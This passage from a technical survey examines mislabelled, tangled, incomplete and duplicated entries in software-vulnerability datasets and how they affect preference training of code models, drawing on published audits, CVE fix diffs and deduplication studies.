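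Risse and colleagues also recorded why labels were wrong. Of the 61 errors in BigVul, 29 were functions that had to change because the commit repaired another function. For example, a repair might add a buffer size to a function's parameters, and every caller then has to pass one. Another 19 errors came from unrelated edits, and 13 came from commits that were not security fixes. Careful selection of commits had nearly removed this last kind of error from DiverseVul, where it accounted for only one of 35, but 23 functions had still changed only to accommodate a repair elsewhere.

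*Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (Croft, Babar and Kholoosi, 2023) reported higher label accuracy, but used a looser test. Two reviewers read 70 functions from each corpus and judged whether the change was relevant to the reported vulnerability, without checking whether the function could be exploited. They counted ambiguous cases as correct. On this test, 54.3% of BigVul's labels and 80% of Devign's were correct.

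Croft and colleagues also checked D2A, which labels a function as vulnerable if a static analyser's warning about it disappeared after a bug fix. They found that only 28.6% of these labels were correct. Jingxuan He and colleagues used a similar before-and-after test to choose commits for SafeCoder, so their pairs are worth checking too. D2A's low accuracy may not carry over to SafeCoder, because more than 97% of D2A's warnings belonged to the analyser's least reliable class.

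### Testing every function

Reading every function in a corpus is too slow, so Zhang and Chen applied the procedure from the zstd example to all 35,849 functions marked vulnerable in their copies of BigVul, PrimeVul and DiverseVul. The agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.0 running in the coding tool Claude Code, rebuilt each project as it was before the fix. It worked out from the diff how the flaw might arise, wrote an attack and revised it until it succeeded or the agent reached a stopping condition. It also ran the attack on the fixed version where it could. The audit took about 20 minutes per function and cost $60,000 in total.

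Zhang and Chen counted a function as confirmed as vulnerable if the agent observed a real failure and traced it to that function. To overturn a label, they required seven kinds of evidence besides a failed attack, since the agent may have tried the wrong input. These included proof that the disputed line had run and that the test could have detected the suspected flaw. They also required an explanation based on the source code, such as an existing check that handles the dangerous input. Functions that met neither standard remained undecided.

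| Outcome | BigVul | PrimeVul | DiverseVul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 4,412 (40.5%) | 5,537 (92.2%) | 10,561 (55.7%) |
| Label overturned | 4,730 (43.4%) | 87 (1.4%) | 2,002 (10.6%) |
| Attacked but undecided | 1,480 (13.6%) | 374 (6.2%) | 6,127 (32.3%) |
| Not successfully tested | 278 (2.6%) | 6 (0.1%) | 255 (1.3%) |
| Total | 10,900 | 6,004 | 18,945 |

Even if every unresolved BigVul function were vulnerable, the corpus's label accuracy would be only 57%. DiverseVul's accuracy is much less certain because a third of its functions are unresolved.

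Two of the researchers reviewed a random sample of 581 decisions without knowing what the agent had decided. They agreed with 90% to 92% of its confirmations, depending on the corpus, and with 93% to 99% of its decisions to overturn a label. They had helped write the criteria, so their review shows that the agent applied those criteria well, but it is weaker evidence that the criteria are right.

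For an outside check, Zhang and Chen compared the agent's decisions with the labels from the two earlier audits. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement rate and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. On BigVul, the agent agreed with Risse and colleagues on 77.2% of the functions that both had decided, where chance would give 49.5%, so kappa was 0.55. The two human audits also had a kappa of 0.55 with each other. The agent's kappa with Risse and colleagues on DiverseVul was slightly lower, at 0.50, and its kappa with Croft and colleagues on BigVul was only 0.36. The agent therefore agrees with Risse and colleagues about as well as the two human audits agree with each other, though none of them agree especially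 well.

Of the 21 disagreements with Risse and colleagues on BigVul, 17 are functions that the agent confirmed as vulnerable and the reviewers called secure. In seven cases the reviewers placed the reported flaw in another function from the same commit, and in ten they thought the commit was not a security fix. Both sides could be right, because Zhang and Chen confirm a function if it has any security-relevant defect, even one that is unrelated to the CVE and that the commit doesn't fix.

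That exception is important for preference training because, if the commit does not remove the defect, both answers contain it and the model learns whatever else the commit changed. One DiverseVul function, for example, had an overflow both before and after its supposed fix. A safer way to build pairs from this audit is to take only the confirmed functions where the same attack succeeds on the old version and fails on the new one. This is possible because Zhang and Chen keep the test logs and package many of the experiments so that others can rerun them.

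The builder should also compare the stored function with the project's source code. One BigVul entry contains only 23 lines of a 129-line function, and the invalid memory access is in the missing part. The label may be right for the original function, but a model trained on the entry would be trained on code that lacks the flaw.

The audit also gives some idea of what models learn from wrong labels. When Zhang and Chen trained and tested LineVul, a vulnerability detector, on BigVul's original labels, 90.7% of the functions it flagged were labelled vulnerable. When they tested the same trained model against the corrected labels, this precision fell to 46.7%, while the share of vulnerable functions it caught hardly changed. It had apparently learned to recognise functions that fix commits tend to change, whether or not they contained a flaw. A model trained on preference pairs could learn the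 same pattern and express it in the code it writes.

### Why the audits disagree

| Audit | Functions checked | BigVul | DiverseVul | Other corpora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 50 from DiverseVul, 50 from a merged set | 25% | 60% | CVEfixes 51.7%, CrossVul 47.8% |
| Ding and colleagues | 50 per corpus | – | – | SVEN 94%, Devign 24% |
| Risse and colleagues | 100 per corpus | 39% | 65% | Devign 47% |
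| Croft and colleagues | 70 per corpus | 54.3% | – | Devign 80%, D2A 28.6% |
| Zhang and Chen | All those marked vulnerable | 40.5% | 55.7% | PrimeVul 92.2% |

Some of the spread is due to small samples. Chen and colleagues' figures for BigVul and CVEfixes come from the same 50 functions, some of which belong to more than one corpus. The published percentages fit 8 correct labels out of 32 for BigVul and 15 out of 29 for CVEfixes, which give 95% confidence intervals of about 13% to 42% and 34% to 69%. The BigVul estimate is therefore compatible with the 39% and 40.5% from the larger audits. The other four audits have no estimate for CVEfixes. Chen and colleagues used only its C and C++ functions, so the 51.7% doesn't measure label accuracy for its JavaScript or PHP functions.

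Croft and colleagues and Risse and colleagues accepted different shares of the BigVul labels they audited because they disagreed about what "vulnerable" means. Sampling cannot explain the difference, since all 70 functions in the smaller audit are also in the larger one. Croft and colleagues accepted 38 of those 70 labels, while the agreement rates that Zhang and Chen report imply that Risse and colleagues accepted 26.

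The studies differ most on which labels are correct when a flaw involves more than one function. Suppose a function called `read_label` takes a length from a network packet and passes it to `set_label`, and one commit adds a check to both. Croft and colleagues would accept both labels, since they count the caller of a vulnerable function as correctly marked. Risse and colleagues would accept only `set_label`, because they treat only the called function as vulnerable when a check in either place would fix the problem. Chen and colleagues might reject both, because they count a label as wrong when the vulnerability is spread across several functions or cannot be recognised from one function alone.

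Applied literally, the last part of that rule would exclude almost every vulnerable function. Risse and colleagues confirmed 151 vulnerable functions across their three samples, and every one required information from outside the function, usually what another function did or what values the arguments could take. Chen and colleagues accepted 60% of the DiverseVul labels, so they must have applied their rule less literally.

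None of these definitions quite fits preference training, where a pair is useful if the change makes the function safer. Two of the three definitions exclude the pair for `read_label`, but it would be useful because it teaches a model to check a length that comes from the network. Label accuracy therefore underestimates the number of useful pairs in cases like this, and overestimates it when the function had a defect that the commit did not remove.

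Pairs can still be useful, too, when judging whether a function is vulnerable requires outside information. A model can learn to check a length before copying without knowing whether the original callers had already checked it. It may add unnecessary checks, but that is usually a much smaller problem than leaving out a necessary one.

### PrimeVul's two labelling rules

To avoid most of the wrong labels without reading every function, Ding and colleagues keep a function only if it satisfies at least one of two rules.

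The OneFunc rule marks a function as vulnerable if it is the only function that a security commit changed. For example, if the commit really is a security fix and it changed only `set_label`, the flaw was most likely in that function.

A function passes the NVDCheck rule if the description in the CVE record names the function, as in "buffer overflow in set_label", or if it names the file and the commit changed no other function in that file. The rule lets Ding and colleagues keep some of the commits that change several functions.

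Ding and colleagues checked 50 functions from each rule and found 86% of the OneFunc labels and 92% of the NVDCheck labels to be correct. The samples are too small to show that NVDCheck is better. Three of OneFunc's seven errors were functions whose changes had nothing to do with a vulnerability, because the rule depends on the commit having been correctly listed as a security fix. Tests by Zhang and Chen support the overall result. They confirmed 92.2% of PrimeVul's functions and overturned only 1.4% of its labels, compared with 43.4% for BigVul, which Ding and colleagues drew on. Zhang and Chen used a broader standard for confirmation, but that doesn't explain such a large difference between the corpora.

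The two rules achieve this by discarding many functions. Ding and colleagues started with a pool that included up to 18,945 vulnerable functions from DiverseVul alone, and PrimeVul has 6,968. At most about 37% remained after applying the rules and removing duplicates. PrimeVul has almost exactly one vulnerable function per commit.

These rules would exclude the whole zstd commit. It fails OneFunc because it changes four functions. It also fails NVDCheck because the CVE description refers to "one-pass compression functions" without giving a function or file name. Excluding the three logging pairs does no harm, but the rules would also exclude the pair with the missing capacity check.

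Preference data from PrimeVul will therefore mostly show repairs that fit inside one function. Repairs that move a check from one function to another, or add a parameter and update every caller, will be rare. This may be acceptable, since a single function is a poor way to show such repairs, but a model trained on these pairs will get little training in security decisions that involve several parts of a program.

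### Useless pairs and reversed pairs

A wrong label in preference data usually produces a pair whose two answers are equally safe, like the three logging pairs from zstd, and the model learns a habit irrelevant to security. A reversed pair has the vulnerable code as its chosen answer and trains the model towards the flaw.

A builder can reverse a pair by mistaking the commit that introduced a vulnerability for the one that fixed it. Developers often link to both when they discuss a bug, so Chen and colleagues ignored links in comments that contained "introduced" or "first included". They also read every commit that changed ten or more functions and removed those that had introduced a vulnerability. A smaller commit that introduced a vulnerability could still end up in the dataset if the comment linking to it used different words.

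Label smoothing is a common way to make DPO less sensitive to reversed pairs. It assumes that each stated preference is wrong with some probability $\varepsilon$ and gives some weight to the opposite order:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\varepsilon} = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(u) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-u), \qquad u = \beta(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)$$

With $\varepsilon = 0$ this is the ordinary DPO loss for one pair. The value $\sigma(u)$ is the probability, under the model's implied rewards, that the chosen answer is better. It starts at 0.5, and the slope of the loss shows where training pushes it:

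$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}_{\varepsilon}}{du} = \sigma(u) - (1-\varepsilon)$$

The slope is zero when $\sigma(u) = 1-\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, training on a pair stops at 0.9 instead of pushing on towards certainty. This target is the same for every pair, whatever the two answers contain:

| Pair | Suitable value of σ(u) | Target without smoothing | Target with ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
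| Capacity check added | Near 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Debug logging added | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Capacity check removed (reversed pair) | Near 0 | 1 | 0.9 |

Smoothing helps with a reversed pair because correct pairs counteract it. Suppose ten pairs involve the same kind of capacity check and one is reversed. If the model learns a single preference from all ten, the target probability for the check is 0.9 in nine pairs and 0.1 in the reversed one. The loss is lowest at $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$, so the model still prefers the check. A model could also memorise the reversed pair separately, and smoothing then limits how strongly it prefers the vulnerable answer.

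All three logging pairs favour the version with logging and no correct pairs oppose them, so the model settles at 0.9 for logging, as it does for the capacity check. At the first step, smoothing reduces the push from 0.5 to 0.4 on all four pairs, so logging still accounts for three-quarters of the total. Raising $\varepsilon$ weakens the useful lesson about the capacity check as much as the useless one about logging, and at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the model learns neither.

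A stricter correction for reversed pairs makes the problem slightly worse. It subtracts the second term instead of adding it, then divides by $1-2\varepsilon$, so that the errors from reversed pairs cancel out on average. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the first push on every pair, including the logging pairs, becomes $0.5/0.8 = 0.625$, which is stronger than in ordinary DPO.

Some irrelevant edits will cancel out in a large corpus, for example if some commits add logging and others remove it. But fix commits probably also include several kinds of edits that mostly go in one direction and so will not cancel out, such as adding error messages or passing extra arguments.

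The simplest remedy is to delete the useless pairs. A builder could instead keep them and set $\varepsilon = 0.5$ for those pairs alone, which discourages the model from preferring either version. Both approaches require identifying the useless pairs. For C and C++, the 6,819 labels that Zhang and Chen overturned are a good place to start, although the changes to a few of those functions may have made them safer.

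## Fixes that are not about security, and fixes that are incomplete

A preference pair can be flawed even when the old function was vulnerable, because DPO rewards whatever changed between the two versions. Many changes in security commits are unrelated to security, and some repairs fix only part of the vulnerability.

### Unrelated changes

Programmers often put several kinds of work into one commit, which researchers call a tangled commit. *CLEANVUL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes one from ThingsBoard, a platform for managing connected devices, that fixes cross-site scripting but also corrects a licence notice, adds a test and removes some unneeded imports. In a commit to the Java framework Spring with the message "Polishing and minor refactoring", only two of the 164 changed lines fixed a vulnerability, according to *Code Change Intention, Development Artifact and History Vulnerability*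 (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025).

Li and colleagues read 136 function changes that came from supposed security commits but did not fix a vulnerability, and sorted them by purpose:

| Kind of change | Number | What a preference pair would teach |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 56 (41.2%) | Prefer the newer version of a test |
| Ordinary bug fixes and new features | 52 (38.2%) | Prefer code that works better or does more |
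| Supporting changes, such as adapting to a new library version | 20 (14.7%) | Call the library in the new way |
| Refactoring | 7 (5.1%) | Prefer one arrangement of the same behaviour |
| Documentation | 1 (0.7%) | Add a comment |

Ordinary bugs rank so high partly because keyword searches selected many of the commits. One commit changed a computer game's rule about attacking peaceful towns, and the search selected it because it matched the word "attack".

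Some of these pairs do more harm than others. A bug fix at least trains the model to prefer working code, but a supporting change can be useless outside its project. For example, when the developers of the Druid database updated two libraries to remove two CVEs, they also had to change some calls to those libraries. The fix was a new version number, which is not part of any function, so a corpus of functions would contain only the changed calls.

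*Autoregressive, Yet Revisable* (2026) offers some evidence of the effect on a trained model. Its model learns from CVE commits to go back and correct its own code while writing it, and tangled commits made it start corrections too often. To reduce this, the model was trained mainly on commits that change one function in one continuous block. That criterion would include the repair of `set_label` but not a repair that adds one check at the top of a function and another at the bottom.

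### How common they are

In *MONO*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used a language model to classify all 20,305 patches in MegaVul, a corpus of C, C++ and Java fixes. They gave the model the diff, the commit message and, where available, the developers' discussion of the change. They withheld the CVE description because it focuses on the damage an attacker could do and biased the model toward labelling patches as security fixes. They asked the model whether the old code contained a condition that could compromise security and whether the change was meant to remove it. If not, the model assigned the patch to one of three groups: tests and logging, supporting edits such as comments and style, or ordinary bug fixes and features.

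The model classified 6,344 patches, or 31%, as not about security. About 86% of these were ordinary bug fixes or new features, and 3% were tests or logging.

Three experts then checked 500 of the decisions without seeing the model's answers. They confirmed all 350 patches that the model had confidently labelled as security fixes, but found that 19 of the 150 it had rejected were also security fixes, typically for subtle flaws such as memory leaks. The filter therefore kept 350 of the 369 real fixes in the sample, or 94.9%. The paper reports 96.2%, which is the share of all 500 decisions that were correct. If the model was wrong about the same share of all the patches it rejected, the true figure for MegaVul is nearer 27% than 31%.

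A single commit can account for many of these errors. MegaVul labelled 15 functions vulnerable based on the fix for CVE-2018-5269 in the computer-vision library OpenCV, but only one of the changes was a security repair. The other 14 labels are wrong, because those changes replaced C's standard `assert` with OpenCV's own `CV_Assert`. That may be an improvement within OpenCV, since compilers often leave `assert` out of release builds. But like zstd's logging macro, `CV_Assert` is useless outside its own project.

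Gao and colleagues also ran their filter on 500 entries from PrimeVul and 500 from CleanVul, the corpus that Li and colleagues built. Experts confirmed that 107 of the PrimeVul entries and 69 of the CleanVul entries were not security fixes. They checked only the entries that the filter had flagged, so these are minimum figures. At least 21% of PrimeVul's changes would then be unrelated to security. Yet Ding and colleagues found that 86% to 92% of PrimeVul's labels were correct, and Zhang and Chen confirmed 92.2% of its functions as vulnerable.

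Small samples explain some of the difference. The 86% comes from 50 functions, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 74% to 93%, which includes the 79% that Gao and colleagues' result allows. Sampling cannot explain the gap with Zhang and Chen, who tested every function. They asked whether the old function had any security-relevant defect, while Gao and colleagues asked whether the change repaired one. If both results are right, at least 13.6% of PrimeVul's entries are vulnerable functions whose change was not a security fix. The flaw probably remains after the commit in some of these, and in others the two teams may disagree about whether a crash counts as a security problem.

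### Undecidable patches

Some patches fix a real vulnerability, but the available code isn't enough to establish why the original code was vulnerable. Gao and colleagues call these cases undecidable. To find them, the researchers had one AI agent trace each flaw from the diff while a second agent fetched the functions, callers and variable definitions that the first one requested. With up to eight rounds for each CVE, the agents explained 4,467 of 5,573 CVEs from MegaVul, which left 1,106, or 19.85%. The researchers examined 100 of the unexplained cases and judged 84 to be undecidable. The other 16 failed because of limitations in the tools. Multiplying 19.85% by 84% gives their estimate that 16.7% of MegaVul is undecidable.

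That estimate depends on the agents' ability. It could be too high, because a stronger model might explain some of the 84%. It could also be too low. In a sample of 50 explanations the agents gave with high confidence, eight were wrong about the cause, and some of those patches may be undecidable too.

One example comes from Keycloak, a program that manages logins. The fix for CVE-2019-14837 mostly deletes lines like this one:

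```diff
 serviceAccountUser.setUsername(username);
-serviceAccountUser.setEmail(username + "@placeholder.org");
```

The deleted line looks harmless. Gao and colleagues explain the fix by an unwritten rule that service accounts, which are used by programs rather than people, should not have made-up addresses. The NVD describes a more concrete danger. Because placeholder.org is a real domain, its owner could request a password reset, receive the email and log in. Keycloak's code does not show who owns the domain. A model trained on this pair might learn to avoid invented addresses at real domains, which would be useful, but the pair is equally consistent with a rule against giving accounts any email address.

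The other example, CVE-2022-20500, is from Android. The fix wraps a call in a `try`/`catch` block, so an error there no longer makes the device restart repeatedly. The old method looked correct because it declared that it could throw an exception, which in Java normally leaves the handling to the caller. A model trained on the pair could learn to catch exceptions wherever they occur. That would sometimes make code less secure, for instance if a program caught the error from a failed signature check and continued.

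Gao and colleagues want to remove undecidable patches because a vulnerability detector may learn to report flaws that are not there. Some of these patches are less harmful to a model that writes code. About a fifth of the undecidable patches add a defensive check that may or may not be necessary. In one video decoder patch, the new code checks whether any input is left before decoding the next block, and experts could not tell whether the decoder would have read too far without the check. Learning to write such a check does little harm even if this decoder did not need it. A builder of preference pairs could therefore keep the defensive checks and discard the patches that depend on the behaviour of a whole system or on a project's unwritten rules.

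### When the fixed version is still vulnerable

The chosen answer can also be at fault. Developers of the Linux file system XFS first repaired an integer overflow, CVE-2012-0038, with a limit on the number of entries in a list:

```diff
 int count;
 count = be32_to_cpu(aclp->acl_ent);    /* read from the disk */
+if (count > XFS_ACL_MAX_ENTRIES)
+    return ERR_PTR(-EFSCORRUPTED);
```

The number on the disk is unsigned and can be as large as 4,294,967,295, but `count` is a signed integer. Any value above 2,147,483,647 becomes negative, so it passes the check for values greater than the maximum. Eighteen days later the developers changed `count` from `int` to `unsigned int`.

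*Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (Qi, Li and Wang, 2026) gives this case as an example of an incomplete fix. Qi, Li and Wang also warn that a series of patches causes problems for datasets, because reversing a later patch may not restore the original code. In the XFS case, reversing the later patch would produce an intermediate version that has the check but is still vulnerable.

Here, unusually, supervised fine-tuning is affected more than DPO, because it would train the model to reproduce the in-between version, including its faulty signed check. DPO needs only the chosen answer to be better than the rejected one, which is true of both pairs. If both pairs use the same prompt, and training puts the in-between version's implied reward 2 above the original's and the final version's 2 above the in-between version's, the final version ends up 4 above the original. The problem arises when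 a corpus has only the first commit, because then nothing teaches the model that the signed check is inadequate.

Qi and colleagues examined 25,113 CVEs with open-source patches and found 1,646 that linked to more than one patch. Of these, 641 had an incomplete first fix and 119 had a fix that introduced a new bug. Another 830 needed separate patches for different branches or projects, so the same repair usually appears several times. In 127 records, the links included the commit that introduced the vulnerability. The NVD has no separate label for such commits, so treating every link as a fix would produce pairs with the secure and insecure versions reversed.

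The NVD's records understate the problem, because nobody may have added the later commits. CVE-2018-8825, a buffer overflow in Google's machine-learning library TensorFlow, has no patch listed at all in the vulnerability databases that Dong, Susilo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Commit*, consulted. An attacker could trigger the overflow with a specially made model file. On 20 March 2018 the developers added stricter checks on the file's structure. But a file can have the right structure and still contain nonsensical values, such as a step size of zero for moving a filter across an image. On 5 April, after 586 unrelated commits, they added checks on those values in another file:

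```diff
+CHECK_GE(stride_height, 1);
 /* ... */
 output_height = (/* ... */) / stride_height;
```

A corpus with only the first commit would miss the second pair, which is more useful for a model that writes code because it shows a simple check before a division. But `CHECK_GE` stops the whole program when the condition is false, so in a server the same line would let an attacker cause a crash. The label "fixed" therefore safely implies only that the new version is better in one respect.

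Dong and colleagues searched 30 projects and found that 756 of 3,269 patches, or 23%, consisted of several commits. Qi and colleagues found only 6.6%, even though they count copies of a fix for different branches and Dong and colleagues do not. The 30 projects are unusually large and busy, but missing links in the NVD probably also explain part of the difference. The search tool makes mistakes too, and in a test it recovered exactly the right set of commits for 104 of 188 known multi-commit patches.

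The most direct way to check a fix is to attack the patched version. Afonso, Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *x.js*, collected 1,159 working exploits for packages written for Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers, and ran each exploit against the patched version where one exists. In two packages, the latest release was still exploitable although the advisory listed the flaw as patched. They call a patch valid if it stops the exploit, but note that another variant of the attack might still succeed.

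A builder without exploits can still look for later commits that change the same function. About 81% of the multi-commit patches that Dong and colleagues found were complete within a month, so pairing the original function with its version a month later would catch many of the follow-up repairs. It would also include any unrelated edits made during that month.

### Recognising a security fix

Builders have tried four main ways to separate security fixes from other commits, and each loses a different kind of repair.

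| Filter | Keeps | Loses | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords in commit messages | Fixes whose authors mention the flaw | Fixes with vague messages | Accepts any commit with the right words |
| Analyser run before and after | Flaws that match a rule | Missing checks with no pattern; projects it cannot analyse | Accepts an edit that only silences the alert |
| Language-model judge | Fixes whose purpose is clear from the diff and message | Subtle memory errors | Takes any defensive code for a security fix |
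| Agent that reads the repository | Fixes that depend on code elsewhere in the project | Fixes whose reason lies outside the code | Relies on similar names and topics |

Keyword search is practical for millions of commits, but most of the changes it finds are not vulnerability fixes. Li and colleagues searched 5.35 million commits this way and got 43,029 changed functions. In a hand-checked sample of 487, only 28.7% were vulnerability fixes. Keyword search also misses fixes that developers describe vaguely, sometimes to avoid alerting attackers. Yang and colleagues cite a commit whose whole message is "fixed #2475". The commit adds a short check that prevents an out-of-bounds read, but only the linked bug report explains this. Searching for "fix" would find this commit, but also many ordinary bug fixes.

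The before-and-after analyser test that Jingxuan He and colleagues used for SafeCoder does not depend on the commit message. But it rejects nearly all commits, and D2A's low label accuracy is a reason to check the few it accepts.

Li and colleagues filtered their keyword results by first removing tests, which they identified by file and function names. GPT-4 then read both versions of each function, the commit message and the other functions in the commit, and scored the change from 0 to 4. The share of real fixes was 90.6% among changes that scored at least 3 and 97.3% among those that scored 4.

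If the hand-checked sample is representative, the 43,029 changes included about 12,300 real fixes, and the filtering that produced this accuracy discarded many of them. The 8,198 changes that scored 3 or more contain about 7,400 real fixes, and the 6,368 that scored 4 contain about 6,200, so the stricter threshold discards about half. Even so, experts confirmed at least 13.8% non-security changes among CleanVul entries from this top-scoring group.

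Gao and colleagues' judge had the advantage of access to the developers' discussions. When they removed the discussions for 500 patches, its decision changed on 86, and for 78 of those the experts preferred the decision made with the discussion.

Agents can also look up the code that a change affects. In *Favia*, Storhaug, Sun and Li (2026) gave an agent a CVE, a candidate commit and the repository as it was before that commit. For each CVE, they tested the ten commits that a faster program had ranked as most likely to be the fix. With the best of three models, the agent accepted 98% of the true fixes, but only 39% of the commits it accepted were true fixes. With the same model, a single-pass judge based on Yang and colleagues' method accepted 93% of the true fixes, and 29% of the commits it accepted were true fixes. When most of the wrong candidates were random commits, 82% of the commits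 the agent accepted were true fixes, so tests on random commits make the task look much easier than it is.

One of the hard candidates, a commit to the media player VLC, added a check that a text buffer had opened properly. Two single-pass judges identified it as the fix for CVE-2014-9625, an integer error in VLC's update code. The agent looked for the faulty update function, found that it had already been fixed, and rejected the commit.

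The test counted a commit that fixed some other vulnerability as an error, but such a commit would still make a good training pair, so someone building pairs can be less strict. The 98% overstates the performance of the whole system, because the ranking program had already missed 776 of 1,857 true fixes. The three models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes. Storhaug and colleagues put the agent's cost at about $0.13 per commit, compared with $0.02 for the single-pass judge. Zhang and Chen's agent, which attacked the code, cost about $1.67 per function.

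None of these filters removes unrelated edits from a function that it accepts. A builder could remove them by applying only the security lines to the old version, which for the Spring commit would mean two lines instead of 164. The result would have to compile and pass the project's tests, and no maintainer would have approved that exact version. The builder would also need to know what each line is for, which even people who study the commits cannot always tell. *Agentic Repository Mining* (2026) uses a sample of 212 changed lines from Java bug fixes, and the original annotators had not reached a consensus on 42 of them.

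## Duplicated functions and contradictory labels

A correct fix pair can still cause problems if the corpus contains it several times, or if another pair labels the opposite version as preferred. Copies inflate test scores when they are split between the training and test data. Contradictory pairs mainly affect what the model learns.

### Where the copies come from

Suppose `set_label` belongs to a small open-source library. Other projects often copy such libraries into their repositories, and when somebody discovers the missing check, each project fixes its own copy. If CVE records link to several of these fixes, the corpus will contain the same pair several times. Forks can also produce duplicates. FFmpeg and Libav, two of the six projects in D2A, share most of their code because one is a fork of the other.

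Projects that maintain old releases also apply each fix to every release, a practice called backporting. Ouchebara and Dupont (2026) explain in *Beyond the Diff* that the NVD lists Linux kernel fixes together with their backports. They detected the backports and removed those that repeated a fix in the main version. Linux still supplies 75.1% of the vulnerable C and C++ functions in their corpus, VulSpot, because the kernel's developers have assigned thousands of CVE numbers a year since February 2024.

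One commit can also repair several flaws that have separate CVE numbers. In a relational database such as CVEfixes, a query that joins CVEs to functions then returns each function once per CVE. This may partly explain why *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Li, Bui and colleagues, 2025) found so many repeats in its copy of CVEfixes. When white space was ignored, 22,582 of the 41,829 pairs (54%) repeated another pair. BigVul had only 161 repeated pairs, and PrimeVul had none.

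Merging corpora adds more duplicates. Li, Bui and colleagues found 69.8% of PrimeVul's pairs in DiverseVul, which was one of PrimeVul's sources. They also found 17.3% of BigVul's pairs in PrimeVul, which amounts to about 38% of PrimeVul. BigVul's overlap with PrimeVul's test set is probably smaller, because that set contains the newest commits and BigVul stops in 2019.

### Test functions that also occur in the training data

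Ding and colleagues measured how often a vulnerable function in a test set has an exact copy in the training set. They removed spaces, tabs and line breaks from every function, then compared each vulnerable test function with all the training functions.

| Corpus | Test functions with a copy in training | How the data was split |
|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 12.7% | Public split that several earlier papers used |
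| CVEfixes | 18.9% | At random, 80% for training |
| DiverseVul | 3.3% | At random, 80% for training |
| Devign | 0.6% | Public split |
| PrimeVul | 0% | By commit date, after removing duplicates |

DiverseVul's builders had already removed duplicates, but they had not normalised the spacing first, so copies with different indentation remained.

These figures are minimums because they exclude copies with even one renamed variable. Ouchebara and Dupont looked for near-duplicates in VulSpot's C and C++ functions. When they assigned functions to the training and test sets at random, 57% of the vulnerable test functions had a near-duplicate in training, and for 50% it was the function's own fixed version. Keeping each commit in one set reduced the 57% to 16%. The lower figure is more relevant to preference data, where the two halves of a pair always stay together.

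### The VulRepair audit

VulRepair, which is built on CodeT5, a small language model for code, takes a vulnerable function with a CWE number in front and the faulty lines marked, and writes the corrected code. Its developers trained and tested it on a merger of BigVul and CVEfixes, and reported that it reproduced the real repair exactly in 44% of test cases. Yadav and Wilson (2025), in *R+R*, became suspicious of this result when they saw VulRepair write repairs that required information found only in the repaired code.

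The dataset had 6,776 training examples and 1,706 test examples. Yadav and Wilson removed 1,593 repeats within the training set and 91 within the test set. Of the remaining 1,615 test examples, 796 (49%) were also in the training set. The Association for Computing Machinery had nevertheless awarded the dataset a badge for reusable research materials, which requires an independent audit.

Yadav and Wilson then retrained VulRepair and three other models, first with the shared examples removed from the training set and then with them removed from the test set. Each score is the average of six training runs.

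| Model | Original data | Copies removed from training set | Copies removed from test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulRepair | 40.42% | 8.91% | 13.17% |
| CodeBERT | 33.20% | 5.58% | 8.83% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 38.51% | 5.31% | 9.22% |
| UniXcoder | 40.96% | 4.82% | 9.10% |

The scores in the middle column are lower partly because the models were trained on fewer examples, 4,387 instead of 5,183. VulRepair's scores imply that it reproduced the stored repair for roughly two-thirds of the leaked test examples. For out-of-bounds writes, the weakness in `set_label`, removing the copies from the test set lowered VulRepair's score from 32.7% to 3.5%, although only 33 such examples remained.

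This first search missed some copies because BigVul and CVEfixes labeled the same function with different CWE numbers. When Yadav and Wilson ignored the numbers, they found that 923 of 1,595 test examples (58%) were also in the training set. VulRepair scored 7.14% or 10.27% without these copies, depending on which set they were removed from.

The corrected scores probably understate how many repairs would work, since a correct repair written differently from the developer's counts as wrong. The models could also improve with more distinct examples. Yadav and Wilson first trained them on a deduplicated collection of more than 500,000 ordinary bug fixes, and on the stricter test VulRepair's score rose from 10.27% to 18.67% and UniXcoder's from 6.18% to 26.07%.

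However, extra training data can also introduce copies of test examples. Yadav and Wilson examined the data for a later repair system, which its developers had trained first on bug fixes and then on vulnerabilities. They found 511 of its 1,090 vulnerability test examples among the bug fixes.

How much duplicates raise a score varies by dataset. Croft and colleagues tested the vulnerability detector LineVul before and after removing near-duplicates of training functions from the test sets. They measured its performance with a correlation coefficient that is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for random ones. On D2A, where each distinct function had an average of 57 duplicates, the score fell from 0.774 to 0.141. On BigVul it barely changed, from 0.830 to 0.829.

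Remembering a function helps a detector less than it helps a system that must reproduce a whole repair, because a detector only has to output yes or no. BigVul may also let detectors use an easier shortcut, spaces at the ends of lines. *Mitigating fix reversal* (Bian, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports such spaces in 59% of the functions changed by BigVul's fix commits, compared with 2.3% of unchanged functions. A detector could use them to score well without having seen any duplicated functions.

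### The same function under both labels

Zhang and Chen had an agent attack every function marked vulnerable in three corpora, and they also compared the functions' text. After removing comments and normalising white space, they had 25,807 distinct functions labelled vulnerable. Of these, 2,707 (10.5%) also appeared with a non-vulnerable label, and in 2,210 of those cases the conflicting labels came from different corpora.

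Many contradictory labels do not affect preference pairs. BigVul labels a function safe if a fix commit left it unchanged. If someone later finds a flaw in that function, the same text appears again, labeled "vulnerable". Croft and colleagues found that BigVul's contradictions arose this way. But an unchanged function has no fixed version to pair with, so the "safe" copy is never used as a chosen answer.

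Preference training is affected only when the fixed half of one pair matches the vulnerable half of another. Li, Bui and colleagues found 494 such cases in CVEfixes and 351 in BigVul, about 3% of the distinct pairs in those corpora. They found none in PrimeVul because Ding and colleagues kept only one copy of each function's text.

Such a match is not necessarily an error. Suppose the developers of `set_label` repaired it in two steps:

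| Version | Check before copying the text |
|---|---|
| A | None |
| B | `if (len > sizeof(it->label)) return -1;` |
| C | `if (len >= sizeof(it->label)) return -1;` |

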